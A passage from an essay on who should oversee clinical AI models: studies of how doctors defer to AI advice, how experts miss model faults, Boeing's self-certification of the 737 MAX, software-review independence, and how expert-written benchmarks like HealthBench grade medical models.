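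The 2025 trial also had no group working without AI, which makes the 14 points harder to interpret. Suppose a doctor would score 75% on a case unaided, and correct advice would raise her score to 90%. If she recognizes wrong advice and ignores it, she still scores 75%. The two groups would then differ by 15 points even though nobody had followed an error. Some of the doctors in Pakistan probably did follow errors, but part of the gap may have arisen because they didn't get the benefit of correct advice.

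Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in reply to the trial, arguing that wrong information from any source would have the same effect. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, or hears one from a senior colleague, may well reason from it too. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same wrong suggestion and telling some it came from an AI and others it came from a consultant.

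Even if the objection is right, an AI's errors are no less dangerous. A mistaken referral letter affects one patient, whereas Rao's model scores everyone on the ward every hour. But doctors who build on whatever they are told would gain little from learning how language models work. They would need a habit that protects them from any bad suggestion, and the obvious one is to make up their own minds before they see it.

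### Seeing the AI's answer first

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, use an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, where Xu works, reports that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Physicians did too, and they deferred especially strongly when the AI's explanation came first.

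A doctor who defers to an AI will make fewer errors on average if the AI is right more often than the doctor. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for specialists who either made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions or worked with the AI throughout. Five junior specialists who diagnosed first each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the suggestions, though they also occasionally abandoned a right one. Committing to an answer first therefore doesn't stop doctors from learning from the AI.

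It matters more whether a doctor examines the patient before seeing the AI's answer when her job is to check the AI, because she needs her own judgement to compare with that answer. If Rao examines the man in bed nine, judges that he is ill and then sees his low score, she has to explain the disagreement. If she sees the score first, she may decide that he is only tired. When clinicians record their judgements before seeing the score, the hospital can also count how often they abandon a correct judgement because of the model.

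Rao's model makes this order hard to follow. An alert brings the intensive-care team to the bedside, so the team already knows the model's answer when it arrives. The nurse could describe the patient on the phone before mentioning the score, which would let the doctor form at least a rough opinion. But nobody calls when the model misses a patient, and the staff may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

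### Whether clinical experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on experience, which dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and gave them suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

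| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

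In Xu's study, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, whereas medical students deferred to it noticeably more. Explanations affected members of the public most, raising their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by about 21% when it was wrong. Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

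A doctor's accuracy may also stay steady because she ignores the AI completely, which protects her from its errors but also keeps her from benefiting from it. Something like this seems to have happened in a 2024 trial of 50 American physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model on its own scored 16 points higher than the group without it. To judge an overseer, a hospital needs to know how often she rejects bad advice and how often she accepts good advice.

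In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 71% to 83% with a language model's help. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to the right answer 64% of the time. They resisted the model's error in 65% of the cases where they had been right, but there were so few of these cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

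Physicians resisted 92% of wrong answers that came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of those that came with one. They also accepted far more of the right answers when those had citations. The cited and uncited answers may have concerned different questions, so the citation may not explain the whole difference. Still, these were qualified doctors. Asking for a source is normally good practice, but it protects a doctor only if she reads the source.

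Other studies provide little evidence about seniority. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found no relationship between 61 dermatologists' experience and how much they gained from an AI's explanations. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopaedic doctors, and any difference between the intermediate and senior doctors could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The researchers warned that they had too few doctors to rule out a difference. Both studies measured how much doctors gain from AI, which may have little to do with how well they resist its errors.

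Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images, and doctors may behave differently with a patient in front of them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where some doctors received a chatbot's assessment with the patient. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, but it did little better than guessing. They took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. The result is somewhat reassuring, but if the chatbot was usually right, the notes would look alike even if the doctors relied heavily on it. Researchers can't ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, so a trial like this can't show what the doctors would have done with bad advice.

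### Whether technical expertise protects

Unlike other experienced doctors, Rao knows how to build a model. The closest evidence about this kind of knowledge comes from data scientists, and much of it concerns interpretability tools, which show how a model uses its inputs. Such a tool might give Rao a chart of how much a fast breathing rate raises a patient's score.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use such tools. The model used American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had tampered with the records. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38, which is a crude but common way to fill in missing values. The model therefore learned that 38-year-olds were especially likely to be high earners.

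The chart showed an obvious spike at 38, but only four of the 11 questioned it. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The results of a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists were more favorable to builders. Those with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. There were exceptions, including a person with four years' experience who was among the participants shown charts with scrambled labels. The scrambling made the least important inputs appear to be the most important, but this person saw no red flags.

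Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran a controlled experiment with 119 people who had worked in machine learning for more than three years on average. Each answered five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same kind of data. Those without interpretability tools worked from the code and documentation, took about 20 minutes and got 59% right. Those with one of four tools took three to five minutes and got between 41% and 44% right.

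These scores are even worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so someone guessing at random would have scored 40%. The tools seem to have encouraged people to stop at the first answer that looked reasonable.

People who had worked in machine learning for longer were just as likely to settle for a plausible answer, although those who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were less likely to choose the wrong answer that a chart made most obvious. People who doubted their own answers and suspected errors in the data tended to score higher. That correlation was modest, and Kaur and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for later work, but it suggests that a committee should worry if a reviewer is very sure of herself.

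Participants in both studies examined a model that someone else had built, and had little time to study the data. Rao would have known about the 38-year-olds, because she would have filled in the missing ages herself. But she might not have reported them as a fault, for the same reason she doesn't report the missing new arrivals.

Some technical knowledge may even encourage misplaced trust. In another experiment, 96 students on a university AI course and 53 people with no knowledge of AI watched three simulated robots fetch supplies across a field of boulders. The robots moved identically but presented their moves differently. One gave reasons in plain English, one only announced each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers from its decision process without giving a reason for any move.

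Both groups liked the plain-English reasons best. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but rated the robot that displayed numbers as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. Across all the ratings, the students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about twice those of the other group. But people with no knowledge of AI were also impressed by the numbers, sometimes because they couldn't follow them. The groups differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one group were students and the other were online workers. The experiment measured participants' impressions of the robots, and nobody had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice.

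Knowledge of AI may also affect how well people judge their own work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 right but had actually got 13.0, slightly below the 13.7 that ChatGPT scored alone. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated themselves more. A second study, with 452 people and a bonus for accurate self-assessment, replicated the findings. Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

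Technical understanding was weakly correlated (0.21) with how far people overestimated themselves, accounting for about 4% of the variation. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in people judging AI-made videos. Those who reported more AI literacy performed better but overestimated their performance by more.

In both studies, people rated their own knowledge of AI. Someone who overrates their knowledge will probably overrate their test score too, so the correlation may reflect a boastful temperament rather than knowledge. A test of AI knowledge with right and wrong answers would help separate the two. Until someone uses one, these results are weak evidence that learning about AI makes doctors overconfident.

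### From training to building

None of these studies is about people like Rao. The doctors in Pakistan learned to use a language model, not to build one, and they had only 20 hours of training, which a fellow on the NHS scheme would pass in the second week. The data scientists could build models, but they were not clinicians and had not built the model they examined.

Building a model could make a doctor either more or less sceptical of its scores. Rao may remember patients whom early versions scored absurdly low, an experience that a course can't easily reproduce. But she also knows why the model gives the scores it does, so she may find a reason to excuse a score that a colleague would call wrong.

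No published study seems to have compared how builders and non-builders review their own models and other people's. Such an experiment would have four groups of results. Non-builders don't have a model of their own, but researchers could give them one.

Suppose researchers recruit 60 clinicians who have trained models before and 60 who haven't. Each gets old records from the same hospital and three months to produce a deterioration model. The experienced clinicians write their own code. The others choose which patients to include, what to predict and when the alert should sound, and an engineer writes the code for them. The records contain the same traps as Rao's, including the new arrivals and the lactate tests. Each clinician then reviews two models in random order, their own and a stranger's. A panel that knows every model's faults counts how many each reviewer finds and how many they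 report wrongly, since a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

The three positions in this debate predict different results. The numbers below are invented, and show how many faults out of ten each kind of reviewer would find if a position were right:

| Position | Builder, own model | Builder, stranger's model | Non-builder, own model | Non-builder, stranger's model |
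|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders oversee AI best | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody should review their own model | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Builders should review other people's models | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

If builders oversee AI best, they should find more faults than non-builders both in their own models and in other people's, and knowing their own model from the inside should help them at least as much as attachment to it hurts them. If nobody should review their own model, both builders and non-builders should do clearly worse on their own, whether the gap between the two groups is large or small. The case for having builders review other people's models requires that builders lose much of their advantage on their own models and beat non-builders by a wide margin on other people's. If that margin is small, a hospital could appoint any careful clinician from outside the project and wouldn't need to find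 one who builds models.

The researchers would also need to give people a reason to want their model to pass, such as a prize or a publication. Offering it to only half of the participants would help separate the effect of incentives from that of the blind spot. If people missed as many faults in their own models without a prize, Rao wouldn't be a safe reviewer even if she had no paper at stake.

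A further test would examine how clinicians use the scores in bedside care. Participants would follow past patients hour by hour, with scores from their own model for some patients and from a stranger's model for others. A few scores would be badly wrong, and the researchers would record who noticed. For each patient, some participants would see the score first and others the notes first. Builders might do well here even if they had reviewed their own models badly. Rao has to question a decision she made months ago to spot a missing group of patients, but she can distrust a low score just by seeing that the patient is grey and sweating.

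## What happened when engineers certified their own products

American aviation has for decades let engineers judge their own employer's products. When Boeing designs an airliner, its employees do much of the work of certifying that it meets government safety rules. The system has a mostly good record, but it also let through the flight-control software that played a central part in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

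### Certifying on the regulator's behalf

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new American airliner before airlines can use it, but it lacks the staff to check everything itself. Hampton (2015) audited the agency for the Transportation Department and counted more than 200,000 aircraft, 1,600 approved manufacturers and 5,400 operators in the industry it oversees. A manufacturer's engineers also know a new aircraft better than a visiting inspector could, and the safety committee turned to Rao for the same reason.

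The law therefore allows the FAA to delegate. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who approve work in the agency's name. The FAA explained in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) that this would let it concentrate on the most safety-critical areas.

Unit members can find that a design complies with the rules, but only the FAA can issue the type certificate, which approves the design as a whole. Unit members can also determine that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, by the law firm Adams and Reese. Hampton found that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

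The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Before ODA, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed about 1,500 representatives with little FAA involvement, and it paid and supervised them. Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for roughly every 60 representatives.

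A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't make the decisions the FAA would make, but that this check no longer existed.

Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record. The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had one passenger death. But pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics also contributed to that record, and many of the aircraft in service were certified under the older system.

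### A late change to the 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing sales to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put bigger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the engines had to go further forward and higher up. The angle between the wing and the oncoming air is called the angle of attack, and when it was already steep, the new engine position tended to push the nose up further. If the angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

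Boeing responded by adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor reported a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

In November 2012, Boeing tested in a simulator what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule had required it to share the documents.

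In 2013, a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe the MCAS software. According to the minutes, emphasizing it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name inside the company but present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA made pilots train in a simulator, and Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with an option on 191 more.

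Late in 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

The most important change came on 30 March 2016, less than a year before certification, when Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed, to meet the FAA's stall requirements. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. After the redesign, Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed.

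People in several offices knew something about the redesign, but few of them knew enough to judge it:

| Who | Their part in certification | What they knew before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approved the redesign | Did not know, when he approved it, that MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had defeated a test pilot |
| FAA test pilots | Took part in flight tests | Knew about the redesign but didn't tell other FAA offices |
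| FAA training specialists | Let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual | Did not know about the redesign |
| FAA office overseeing Boeing | Had delegated the MCAS work to Boeing | Did not know, because Boeing hadn't updated its certification plans |

In June 2016, after MCAS repeatedly worked against a pilot during a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided that the system violated no real requirement. The representative didn't take the concerns to the FAA. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself.

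The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry didn't mention that they had cut the power. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in the same aircraft before it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

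Boeing told the committee that it had disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name many times and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing sometimes did so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special review, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' other controls.

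### What failed at Boeing

A blind spot like the one that might stop Rao from noticing her missing patients explains only part of this, because the people who built the aircraft noticed the main faults years before the crashes. A test pilot found the slow response, and representatives asked about both the single sensor and the repeated activation.

The engineers were much worse at judging how serious the faults were. After the 2016 test flight, one engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," except that a pilot could fight the system and over time end up badly out of trim. That is close to what happened in both crashes. The colleague had described the danger but seems to have assumed that pilots would deal with it. Someone from outside the project who didn't share that assumption might have objected, so the remedy for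 such mistakes is a reviewer with different assumptions.

Managers also put pressure on Boeing's representatives. Boeing surveyed the representatives in 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the internal survey to the committee. Two leaders of the MAX programme told investigators that they knew of the survey but didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem.

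The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. The committee also didn't produce an order telling a representative to keep quiet, but managers may not have needed to give one when everyone on the programme knew that avoiding simulator training was a goal. If pressure was the main cause, Boeing needed to stop people with a schedule to meet from controlling representatives' pay and careers.

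The third possibility, that reviewers never got the information they needed, has the strongest evidence. It also explains a case in which blindness can't have played much part. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80% of its MAX aircraft. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 and didn't tell the FAA. The remedy is a duty to report test results, concerns and late changes to someone who sees the whole system.

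Misjudgement helps to explain why Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The FAA lacked information, probably in large part because of pressure, so it didn't make Boeing fix the system.

Even a well-informed regulator might not have acted. The committee describes two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey completed in 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to the wider survey responded, so the true share could be quite different. Still, the FAA's specialists clearly had expertise and no stake in Boeing's sales, but sometimes lacked the authority to prevail.

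### What the reforms changed

Congress kept delegation, but its 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act addressed all three problems to some extent. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new unit member a manufacturer selects, under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*. Manufacturers must give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it could fail. The law also prohibits supervisors from interfering with unit members, and *49 U.S.C. § 44736* provides for teaching members how to report interference and safety concerns.

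In September 2022, the FAA added a policy requiring manufacturers to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results. The policy also lets unit members speak to FAA certification officials at any time, which removes the buffer that had separated Boeing's representatives from FAA specialists.

The 2020 law also called for an expert panel, which spent a year examining Boeing's safety culture. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and drew on over 250 interviews. They concluded in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing, and the FAA accepted all 53, according to the FAA's *Review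 Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

The FAA had separately taken away Boeing's authority to certify individual aircraft as they left the factory, for the 737 MAX in 2019 after the second crash and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks certifying the aircraft. In July 2026 the FAA returned the authority in full, saying that the two had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

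Taking turns is a sensible way to test self-review, and few industries have tried it. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, and each side inspected different aircraft, which weakens the test. In a stricter test, both sides would inspect the same aircraft without seeing each other's results. A hospital could easily do this with the monthly figures on Rao's model, because two people can analyse the same data.

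The restored authority also has little to do with what went wrong with MCAS. An inspector who certifies a finished aircraft checks that it matches the approved design, so an aircraft with MCAS working as Boeing designed it would have passed. The hospital equivalent is confirming that the IT staff installed Rao's model correctly.

The FAA's own final checks didn't catch everything either. In January 2024, more than four years after the FAA took over the approvals, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in mid-flight. An inspector at the end of the production line can't easily see a fault behind a finished wall. The FAA's administrator said that returning the final checks to Boeing would let government inspectors look for defects earlier in manufacturing, where they may do more good.

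The FAA has continued to approve new Boeing designs, including the MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 Max. It cleared that aircraft in October 2026 after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The MAX 10 is too new for its record to show whether the reforms have worked.

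### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers define a reviewer's independence more precisely. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers verification and validation. Verification checks whether developers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system does what its users need. Both matter because software can follow its specification and still be dangerous, as Boeing's MCAS flight-control software was.

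The standard distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Reviewers have technical independence if they took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They have managerial independence if they belong to a separate organization, choose what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developers' permission. They have financial independence if someone outside the development organization controls their budget, so that a project running late can't save money by cutting the review short. For software whose failure could kill people, the standard generally calls for all three.

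Boeing's representatives were not fully independent technically, managerially or financially. They worked for Boeing, which built the aircraft and paid them, and the team that decided how to present MCAS consulted one of them about it. The FAA was managerially and financially independent of Boeing, but it largely lacked technical independence on MCAS because its staff relied on Boeing's description and had no understanding of their own to compare it with. A bank's in-house model validators are usually somewhere in between, since they didn't build the model but work for the same bank as the people who did.

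NASA applies the standard through a separate programme in Fairmont, West Virginia, which it set up in 1993 after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* led to calls for independent checks on shuttle software. The programme's analysts don't write the software they examine. They answer to NASA's safety organization instead of to mission managers, and they choose which parts to concentrate on. Their core funding comes from the agency, so a mission can't cancel the work to save money. They begin with the requirements, long before there is a finished program to test, because mistakes are easy to correct at that stage. At Boeing, such a team could have asked in 2012 why a reading from one sensor should be enough to move the stabilizer.

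NASA still reviews its own software in one sense, because the analysts and the mission belong to the same agency. A hospital group could copy this arrangement by having a central office pay for reviews and employ the reviewers, while its hospitals build the models.

Evidence for the benefits of independent verification is thin. Supporters usually count the faults that independent teams found and estimate what fixing them later would have cost. This can exaggerate the benefit, because the developers might have found many of those faults in their own testing. In the early 1980s, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried independent verification on two ground-based flight dynamics programs and concluded that it wasn't worth the cost for such software. The trial was small and very old, and failure of the programs would not have killed anyone. Still, it suggests that hospitals should reserve fully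 independent verification for models like Rao's rather than use it on the eye clinic's injection calculator.

### How far the comparison extends to hospitals

Something like the MCAS redesign could easily happen in a hospital. Suppose that, shortly before the launch, Rao improves her model by adding a continuous oxygen reading from a clip on the patient's finger. The IT staff know because they connected the feed, but the nurses' training sheet doesn't mention it, and the committee is still looking at results from the earlier version. If the clip slips off and the model treats the bad reading as real, nurses may get a run of false alarms they can't explain. This could happen even if everyone involved were honest and competent, because each would know only part of what had changed. The committee could prevent it by making Rao report every change, however small, to everyone who approved the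 model.

Boeing also assumed that people would step in when its system failed. Hospitals make the same assumption when they call a model safe because a clinician makes the final decision. Boeing didn't act on a test result that cast doubt on its assumption, and many hospitals have no such test. Rao's hospital could run one in a simulated ward by giving nurses a very ill patient with a falsely low score and timing how long they take to call for help.

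The comparison becomes weaker after release. An airliner's approved design stays the same until someone proposes a change, and air behaves the same way over Seattle and Jakarta. A clinical model can get worse without anyone editing it, as Rao's might when the laboratory buys a new analyser, and its developers may retrain it every few months. A certificate based on last year's test is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about an aircraft. If a hospital pays for one thorough independent review and then leaves the monitoring to Rao, the review protects it only for a while.

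Hospitals also have no equivalent of the FAA. When the FAA lost confidence in Boeing, it could ground the aircraft and send its own inspectors to do the company's checks. If the safety committee lost confidence in Rao, it could switch off her model but might have nobody else to test it. Independent investigators examined both crashes in detail, but if the model misses a patient's deterioration, there may never be an inquiry.

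Rao's model can do far less damage than an airliner, and her incentives are far smaller than Boeing's. But a clinician who is the only judge of her own model has less supervision than the Boeing employees who approved MCAS. They worked under a regulator that could overrule them, although it had too few engineers and too little information.

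## Experts who both train and grade frontier models

Boeing's representatives judged aircraft that their own employer had designed. AI companies have a looser version of this arrangement for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They pay doctors, mathematicians, lawyers and scientists to write material that a model learns from, and they pay people with the same qualifications, possibly the same people, to judge what it has learned. These experts don't need to write code, so they aren't builders in the way Rao is, but they help decide what the model will treat as a good answer.

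### One expert, two jobs

Suppose a company that supplies AI developers with data offers Rao paid evening work. In March she writes ideal answers to questions about patients who are getting worse, and a developer trains a model to imitate them. In April she writes rubrics, checklists that award points for what an answer should contain. The model attempts thousands of cases, software scores each attempt against the rubrics, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In June the company asks her for more rubrics, this time for a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions used to compare models.

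Rao's April and June rubrics may look identical, because the same checklist can train a model or grade it. If she gives every invented patient a full set of blood results, the model gets no practice at asking for missing information, and it still scores well because the benchmark never tests whether it asks. Hiring another doctor in June would help only if that doctor thought differently, but the supplier may have screened both doctors the same way and given them the same instructions.

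One supplier, Surge AI, describes how people with professional experience fill simulated workplaces with realistic tasks for training AI agents. It also publishes rankings of models. The tax test in its *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional assignments with 1,789 files. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met 95% of the rubric in 10.8% of its attempts. Surge AI could benefit from publishing results that are unflattering to AI developers. If it sells tax training data, a test that shows models doing badly at tax helps advertise that data.

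Other benchmarks rely on several suppliers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks that 14 "specialized data partners" helped make, in fields such as law, biology and chip design. Specialists probably make the tasks more realistic. But if some of these partners also sell training tasks, a developer that buys from them may have trained its model on very similar tasks.

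### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a well-documented example of a test that experts wrote for a company. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. Physicians wrote some of them to try to make models fail, and AI generated many others. Each conversation ends with a message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with a total of 48,562 criteria, according to TechRound. A criterion can add as many as ten points, or subtract points if the answer could mislead the user.

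In an invented example, a woman writes that her father has had jaw pain and sweating for an hour, and asks which painkiller to give him. The physician's rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +6 |
| Asks about his other medicines | +4 |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 |

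The score is the points earned divided by the 20 points available. An answer that meets the first two criteria gets 16 out of 20, or 0.8. An answer that explains heart attacks, asks about medicines and then suggests waiting gets 2 out of 20, or 0.1. If the physician had assigned 3 points to the advice to call an ambulance and 10 to the explanation, a model could score quite well without giving that advice.

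Physicians decided what counted as a good answer in each conversation. OpenAI chose the physicians, the kinds of conversation to include and how to combine the scores. It also used its own model, GPT-4.1, as the grader, because no team of physicians could check thousands of answers every time a new model came out.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI compared the grader's judgements with those of doctors and found that the grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. This is a sensible check, but it shows only that GPT-4.1 applies a criterion about as reliably as another doctor would, not that the criterion is right. OpenAI also ran the check on a small set of criteria that several doctors had agreed on, whereas most of the 48,562 criteria rest on a single doctor's judgement.

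An AI grader may also judge its own developer's models differently. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* describes a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-5 that assessed professional work. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. It agreed with the experts less often when the work came from OpenAI's more capable models. Scoring the same answers with AI graders from two or three companies would show whether this affects the rankings.

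OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 32% on HealthBench, and its o3 scored 60% in the spring of 2025. These averages include some bad answers. The score fell by about a third when OpenAI had a model answer the same questions repeatedly and counted only the worst attempts. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. On a harder set of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored 32%, and OpenAI reported 46% for GPT-5 in August 2025. All of these models are now several generations old.

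OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions, and those working alone scored lowest. Physicians could improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians. These scores don't mean that the models were better doctors, because rubrics give points for each useful item and so tend to favour long answers, and few doctors write long chat replies to strangers.

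In April 2026 OpenAI followed HealthBench with a test built on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, such as thinking through a case or writing a note. In *HealthBench Professional*, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues report that at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases. This reduces the chance that one doctor's unusual opinion decides a score.

The choice of questions could help or hurt OpenAI. The company selected examples that were difficult for its current models, which should make them look worse than rivals that fail on different questions. But each example includes a conversation between a physician and an OpenAI product, and a rubric based on those conversations may reflect what the product's users expect. It is hard to say which effect is larger. OpenAI advertised "improved clinical answers" in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT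 for Healthcare* in November 2026, and hospitals that read such a claim should ask who wrote the test behind it.

### A clinic trial and an outside test

OpenAI has also studied what happens when people use a model, which a benchmark score can't show. It worked with Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi and built a tool called AI Consult on an OpenAI model. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician should stop and reconsider.

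Penda's team had already tried reminders based on fixed decision trees, which couldn't cope with the variety of cases, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom and colleagues. The team then tried an earlier AI assistant and learned that the next version had to step in at important moments without overwhelming clinicians with alerts. Robert Korom, the first author, was Penda's chief medical officer, so he was in much the same position as Rao. The other authors included OpenAI employees who had also worked on HealthBench.

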